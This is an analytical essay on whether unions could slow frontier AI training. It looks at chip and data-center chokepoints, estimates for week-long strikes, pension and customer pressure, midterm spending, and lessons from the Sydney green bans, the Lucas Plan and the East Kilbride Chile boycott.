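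The most concentrated part of the AI supply chain is outside the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, where unions have little presence in the industry. A long stoppage there would affect almost every frontier developer, so none would gain much on the others. The full effect would take months, because companies would still have the chips they had already received. South Korean factories supply much of the specialized memory that these chips need, and some of their workers are unionized. When Samsung's largest union struck for several weeks in 2024, the company said production continued normally. American unions have no members at any of these plants, so they could only ask for help.

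Data labelers write sample answers and grade a model's output during the later stages of training. If they all stopped working, some of that training would stall within weeks. But many work for outside contractors, who can move the tasks to another country, and AI models now do some of the grading. Specialists such as doctors and mathematicians are harder to replace than general raters.

Few labelers are unionized. Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint alleging that contract staff who worked on Google's AI through a Hitachi company were illegally silenced about their pay. The workers had no union, and the NLRB can't impose punitive damages even when it finds a violation. The Accenture ruling might help such workers if Google controls enough of their work, because a union could then demand that Google join the negotiations. The workers would probably ask for better pay and steadier work.

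### One week without each group

A comparison of four week-long stoppages shows that the disruption a strike causes has little to do with its effect on frontier AI. The last column gives rough estimates, since nobody has tested this, and assumes that every worker in the group takes part.

| Who stops work for a week | What stops first | Estimated delay to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers | Late-night shows and script revisions | None |
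| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | About half of US container imports | None for current training; perhaps a few weeks at sites waiting for equipment |
| Data center electricians | Wiring at unfinished data centers | About a week for computing power due in the next year or two |
| Researchers at one AI company | New experiments and difficult repairs | Up to a week at that company; less for the industry |

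A writers' strike could take a talk show off the air the same night, but most films would continue production with finished scripts. It would have no noticeable effect on AI companies.

A strike by dockworkers would do the most economic damage. In 2024, economists estimated that an East Coast port strike would cost anywhere from a few billion dollars a week to a few billion a day, and the backlog from a one-week strike might take a month to clear. A strike would delay the opening of some data centers, because transformers and cooling equipment often come by sea, but most AI chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air. A dock strike gets a president's attention very quickly, but one aimed at AI companies would probably be an unlawful boycott.

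If a data center campus takes two years to build, a week-long strike by electricians would add about 1 percent to the construction time, and overtime could make up part of that. Models would keep running in finished data centers, although a site whose maintenance electricians also walked out would have trouble if its power equipment failed.

The estimate for researchers is the least certain. If a company's staff walked out in the fifth week of a 12-week training run, the chips would keep working and software would restart the run after routine faults. If a more serious fault appeared on the second day of the walkout and nobody still at work could fix it, the company would lose five days. If a manager or an AI agent could fix it, the run would finish on time. Either way, the company would lose some of the experiments it had planned for its next model.

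Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies can't withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance. She may be right about the products, which millions of people expect to work every day, and the union at DeepMind would cover mainly product-focused staff. A week of unreliable service could embarrass Google and drive away customers, but it would delay the next model only if the company moved researchers over to fix the problem.

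A week is also very short for a strike. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days to win their AI rules, and a researchers' strike of that length would set a company back badly against its rivals. Highly paid staff could probably hold out that long, but their employer would have plenty of time to hire from competitors, promise larger share grants to anyone who came back, and automate more of the work.

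### Customers and pension funds

Unions can also try to influence whoever supplies AI companies' money. They could start with the University of California, a public institution that buys a lot of software. In May 2026, 2,100 of its technology staff voted to join a union, bringing their bargaining unit to about 8,400 (UCLA Faculty Association, *IT workers unionize at UC*, 2026). One of them, Max Belasco, wrote in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (2026) that they would not stand by while others used AI "in dubious ways." Technology staff often install and maintain what their employer buys, so they are well placed to point out badly tested AI products and ask for better ones.

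Suppose the university paid Google $20 million a year for AI and threatened to cancel unless outside experts tested each model before Google used it internally. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was $403 billion, so the company would be risking about one dollar in every 20,000 of revenue. It would probably offer the university a tested model and keep training the next one as it pleased. A group of several hundred universities, school districts and hospitals would be harder to ignore, especially if other developers accepted the condition. In the private sector, a union could generally only urge employers to adopt such a rule, not write it into a contract.

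Pension funds have much more money. American state and local funds hold roughly $6 trillion, and public employees or their unions often help choose the trustees. On 15 September 2026, Weingarten asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs a council of financial regulators, to investigate the AI industry's rapid growth on borrowed money. AFT (2026) presented that growth as a threat to its members' retirement savings and the economy.

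The letter was about debt, and the investigation it asked for wouldn't restrict what companies train. It could still slow them indirectly if regulators made banks and other lenders more cautious, because companies would then have to either pay more to borrow or build fewer data centers.

Selling shares would do less. When a pension fund sells its Alphabet stock, another investor buys it and Alphabet loses nothing directly. A fund has more effect when it refuses to buy new shares or bonds, but the company can look for other buyers. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could manage without pension money for some time, although its computing commitments are six times as large. Shareholders would also have difficulty changing its policy from within, because the founders keep control of most decisions. Pension trustees also have a legal duty to protect members'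 benefits, so they cannot easily give up returns for a political cause.

The pause Weingarten later called for could lower the value of AI stocks and cause the losses she warned about. Her two positions are more consistent if pension funds reduce their exposure to those stocks first. Teachers would then have less to lose from a limit on development, and their union would find it easier to keep supporting one.

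### Money and votes in the midterms

A federal law could bind every American developer at once, so unions may gain more from elections than from strikes. The AI industry is also spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta financed its own committees for state races. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, so unions that want limits on frontier AI would have at least one wealthy developer partly on their side.

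These early figures are only a rough guide to what the industry spent on the midterms, because committees need not file their year-end reports until 31 January 2027. Unions can raise similar amounts. SEIU alone planned to spend about $200 million on the 2024 elections, but that was a presidential year, and the money had to cover everything the union cared about. An AI committee can judge a candidate on AI alone, while a union that threatened to abandon a reliable supporter of higher wages over her vote on AI training runs would have to justify that to its members.

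Unions also have people who can knock on doors. About a fifth of voters in 2024 lived in a union household, but these voters don't all follow the union's advice. Suppose a congressional district has 80,000 eligible voters in union households and a campaign raises their turnout by three percentage points, or 2,400 people. If 55 percent of them choose the union's candidate, she gains a net 240 votes (1,320 to 1,080), enough to decide only a very close race.

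Unions probably have more influence in primaries, where fewer people vote and several candidates compete for the same endorsement. Becerra made his promise on driverless trucks in such a primary. No union appears to have won a similar promise on frontier AI in 2026. Weingarten called for a pause four weeks after the midterms, too late for the AFT to ask candidates about it before endorsing them. The union could ask the 2028 presidential candidates before making an endorsement.

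## When workers have refused to build or supply something

No union appears to have stopped a company from training a frontier model, so the best evidence on whether workers could comes from other industries. In the 1970s, three groups of workers in Australia and Britain tried to control what they built, made or serviced. They objected to the product itself or wanted to make something else, unlike the West Coast dockworkers of 1960, who let employers bring in machinery in exchange for compensation.

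### The green bans in Sydney

In the early 1970s, developers were tearing down much of inner Sydney to make room for office towers, luxury apartments and expressways. The New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers' Federation had about 11,000 members, who did the digging, concreting and scaffolding on these projects. Led by its communist secretary, Jack Mundey, the branch began refusing work that local residents opposed. Mundey later named these refusals "green bans."

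The first green ban, in June 1971, protected a patch of bushland called Kelly's Bush. A meeting of 600 residents asked for the ban, according to The Conversation's *Bondi Pavilion green ban*. Union members refused to work at Kelly's Bush, and refused to work at some other Sydney building sites until work on the bushland stopped, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Jack Mundey, 1976*.

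The branch waited for residents to approach it. According to Commons Library's *Green Bans*, residents had to hold a public meeting to request the ban and show widespread concern, and the union's members had to support it. The laborers also needed help from another union, whose members drove the bulldozers. In *Green Bans Forever*, Hogg considers those drivers instrumental in preventing demolition.

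Hogg counts more than forty bans between 1971 and 1975, which held up construction worth about 3 billion Australian dollars. *Much more than green bans* (Burgmann and Burgmann, 2011) puts the value at 5 billion. Even the lower figure is more than $270,000 per branch member, at 1970s prices.

Many of the places the bans protected are still there. The bans kept office blocks out of The Rocks, the site of the first British settlement in Australia, and a sports stadium out of Centennial Park. They also saved more than 100 buildings that the National Trust, a conservation body, later thought worth preserving. Governments responded with better planning laws, which could protect such places when the union no longer could.

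The branch sometimes stopped work on a project to win a demand unrelated to it. In June 1973 a residential college at Macquarie University expelled a gay student, and union members stopped work on a lecture theater and other university buildings until the university reinstated him. This is probably the closest precedent for electricians who might stop work on a data center until its owner agreed to outside testing of its AI models.

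The state government called the bans industrial anarchy, and *The Sydney Morning Herald* argued that a union had no right to overrule approved projects. That objection had some merit in Victoria Street, where the National Trust came to support a $20 million redevelopment but a residents' group still opposed it because it lacked cheap housing. Both groups could claim to speak for the public, and the union sided with the residents although nobody had elected it to choose between them.

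The Conversation blames an alliance of government, employers and rival unions for ending the bans. The union lost its official registration, which had given it standing in Australia's system for settling labor disputes. In October 1974 the federation's national secretary, Norm Gallagher, set up a competing branch in Sydney, and employers insisted that laborers join it. A recession had begun by then, so members who held out couldn't easily find other work. The old branch gave up in March 1975, and the national union expelled Mundey and other leaders.

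Most historians attribute the movement's rise in this union to changes inside it, such as its communist leaders and its unusual democracy. Officers earned a laborer's wage and had to return to building sites after six years at most. Hogg finds this explanation incomplete, because other militant, communist-led unions in Sydney also enforced the bans and got much less attention. He also disputes the common view that newspapers helped the movement or were at worst neutral, and quotes much hostile coverage. If he is right, a ban can last for years without favorable press coverage.

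### The Lucas Plan

Lucas Aerospace made aircraft parts in Britain, and about half its output was military. It laid off some 5,000 people between 1970 and 1975. Shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives in each factory, formed a joint committee across the company's sites and asked members what else they could make. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) describes the plan the stewards published in January 1976. It ran to about 200 pages and proposed 150 products, including dialysis machines, heat pumps, and a bus that could also run on railway tracks.

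Management turned it down within months. It said military aircraft were socially useful because the country needed defending, and that recent defense cuts had done the company little harm. It expected about £200 million in military orders over the next decade. It also refused to recognize the stewards' committee and told the stewards to use the usual union channels. Mike Cooley, one of the stewards, thought the company was mainly worried about power shifting to the workers. Both explanations could be true, since a company with plenty of orders has little reason to let its staff choose its products.

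The stewards appealed to the Labour government. Tony Benn had encouraged them as industry secretary in 1974, but by 1976 he had moved to another post. His successors praised the plan and referred the stewards to a confederation of engineering unions, which said its constitution did not allow it to recognize such committees. The confederation dealt with management itself, mainly about jobs. After the Conservatives won the 1979 election, the plan had no chance of government support. Lucas never adopted the plan, and it dismissed Cooley in 1981.

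Sympathetic accounts blame the ministers and union officials. Grahame Thompson, a reviewer in *Marxism Today*, thought instead that the stewards had proposed too many products without showing that anyone would buy them. McLoughlin emphasizes that the government bought weapons from companies like Lucas and valued the jobs and exports they provided, so ministers were reluctant to interfere.

The stewards also had little leverage over the company. They argued for other products but did not organize a refusal to make weapons, so management could reject the plan without losing output.

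### The engines at East Kilbride

In September 1973, Hawker Hunter jets attacked the presidential palace in Santiago, Chile, during the military coup that brought General Augusto Pinochet to power. A Rolls-Royce factory at East Kilbride, near Glasgow, serviced the jets' engines. In March 1974, Bob Fulton, a shop steward there, refused to work on one. *No Truck with the Chilean Junta!* (Jones, 2014) recounts how the factory's union committee backed him and boycotted all eight Chilean engines there.

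The Chilean contract was worth £70,000 a year, a very small part of the company's business, and no workers lost hours or pay because of the boycott. The national engineering union endorsed the boycott in May. But in September, after requests from Rolls-Royce and the government, it ordered the East Kilbride workers to finish the engines. The workers reassembled them with the bolts loose, packed them without protection against corrosion, and left the crates out in the rain.

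Transport workers then refused to move the crates. Four engines left the factory secretly in 1975 and eventually reached Chile. In August 1978, after a court confirmed that Chile owned the other four, 1,500 workers met and decided not to help remove them, but also not to break the law by blocking their removal. Later that month, while most of the staff were on vacation, trucks with false license plates collected the engines before dawn.

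Accounts differ on how much of Chile's air force the boycott grounded. According to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018), East Kilbride was the only plant in the world that serviced these engines, and the boycott grounded most of the air force for years. The filmmaker Felipe Bustos Sierra puts the share at half in *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015). Jones makes no such claim, and mentions that a Rolls-Royce subsidiary in Brazil was expected at the time to take over the maintenance. A Hawker Hunter has one engine, so eight missing engines could directly ground at most eight planes. The larger claims depend on whether Chile could get its other engines serviced elsewhere.

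The political effect is easier to see. The boycott pushed the national union to tell its members to refuse all military work for Chile, and it embarrassed a Labour government that had condemned the coup but was still honoring old arms contracts. But Pinochet stayed in power until 1990. In 2015 Chile gave three of the workers one of its highest honors for foreigners.

Members of the same union were building two submarines for Chile's navy at the Scott Lithgow shipyard, down the River Clyde. The union told them to stop too, but about 500 engineers voted unanimously to carry on, partly because a boycott would have put hundreds of people out of work. Jones concludes that members' livelihoods influenced these decisions more than anything else. She found one real exception, a group of 600 unemployed sailors in Liverpool who refused jobs on a shipping line that served Chile, though they eventually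 signed on when they needed the money badly enough.

### Conditions for a refusal

| Condition | Green bans | Lucas Plan | East Kilbride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a physical chokepoint | Yes, with the bulldozer drivers | Perhaps, but not used | Yes, over eight engines |
| Other work available | Yes, until the recession | No; layoffs prompted the plan | Yes, in the same factory |
| Allies outside the union | Residents and conservationists | Left-wing politicians and peace groups | Campaigners for Chile |
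| Members' consent | Yes, at meetings | For the plan, but not for a stoppage | Yes, even against the national union |
| The law | Fairly permissive at first | No duty to negotiate over products | Refusing was safer than obstructing |

The law on secondary boycotts was looser than it is now. Australia did not ban them nationally until 1977, and Britain began to restrict them in 1980. Even so, lawyers warned the East Kilbride workers that they could be jailed for contempt of court for blocking the trucks, while refusing to lift an engine risked only dismissal.

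Allies don't seem to be enough, because the Lucas stewards had plenty and still lost. The shipyard vote shows that an order from union headquarters isn't enough either. A national union president who wanted members to refuse work on frontier AI would have to persuade the members who do that work.

This list of conditions should be treated with caution because it is based on three famous cases, which people have celebrated with books, a film and a Sydney park named after Mundey. Workers who considered a boycott but kept working are much harder to find in the record. In the early 1970s, a great many unions in Australia and Britain controlled some chokepoint and had members who could find other jobs, yet few of them tried anything like a green ban. The conditions may therefore make a refusal possible without making it likely. Jones's shipyard is a useful case because the workers there did not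 refuse, but historians would need many more cases like it to say which conditions matter.

### Data center builders

Like Sydney's laborers, American data center electricians control access to a physical site, and many people living nearby would welcome their help. A union local could follow the Sydney procedure by waiting for residents to ask, attending their public meeting and putting the request to its members.

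The members would probably vote against refusing to build data centers. A Sydney laborer who refused to knock down a terrace of old houses could earn the same wage on an office tower a mile away. But for many American electricians, the boom in work comes from data centers, which puts them in much the same position as the engineers at Scott Lithgow.

Union construction workers might agree to refuse one especially unpopular data center campus while building five others. That would be closer to a real green ban, since the Sydney union also kept building most of what developers wanted. But it would hardly slow frontier AI, and a developer could often replace the workers with a nonunion contractor. No-strike promises and American boycott law would also be obstacles.

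### AI researchers

Researchers at AI companies can easily find other jobs, so they meet the condition that the shipyard workers did not. How closely they resemble the East Kilbride workers depends on what they refuse to do. Rolls-Royce could manage without £70,000 a year, but an AI company whose staff refused to train more capable models would lose its main line of work, and would fight the refusal much harder.

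A narrower refusal would be more likely to succeed. If 30 researchers declined to build the software that lets copies of a model design its successor, but kept working on everything else, the company could still sell its products and pay its staff. It might resist anyway if it was counting on automated research to keep up with rivals.

The company could also give the job to someone else. Fulton's refusal held because everyone on the factory floor belonged to a union and the stewards could quickly spread a decision among 3,000 people. At most AI companies, where organizing has barely begun, a manager could reassign the task the same day, perhaps to an AI agent.

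Researchers could instead follow the Lucas stewards and propose other products, such as specialized medical models in place of a more powerful general one. The company would probably answer, as Lucas did, that it already had customers and its work was useful. A government that wanted frontier AI for defense might be as reluctant to overrule the company as the Labour ministers were to overrule Lucas. Without a credible threat to stop work, the researchers would rely on management to agree.

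### A training run can move

The residents of Hunters Hill wanted to keep Kelly's Bush, so they would still have won if the developer had built the same houses in another suburb. People who fear a dangerous AI model gain much less if its developer trains it in another country, because the finished model could do the same harm from there.

To move a training run, a company needs enough chips and electricity at the new site, and building a data center there first could take a year or more. But a company with spare capacity abroad could probably move the run within weeks. The interrupted run also wouldn't deteriorate as Chile's engines did in the Scottish weather, since a company can normally restart it from a saved copy.

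A ban on one site could therefore delay AI development for a while, especially while chips are scarce. Sydney's union held its bans for up to four years, long enough for governments to start changing the planning laws. Those laws only had to protect land in New South Wales. For a delay in AI development to have a lasting effect, a law would have to deal with companies that could train the same model elsewhere.
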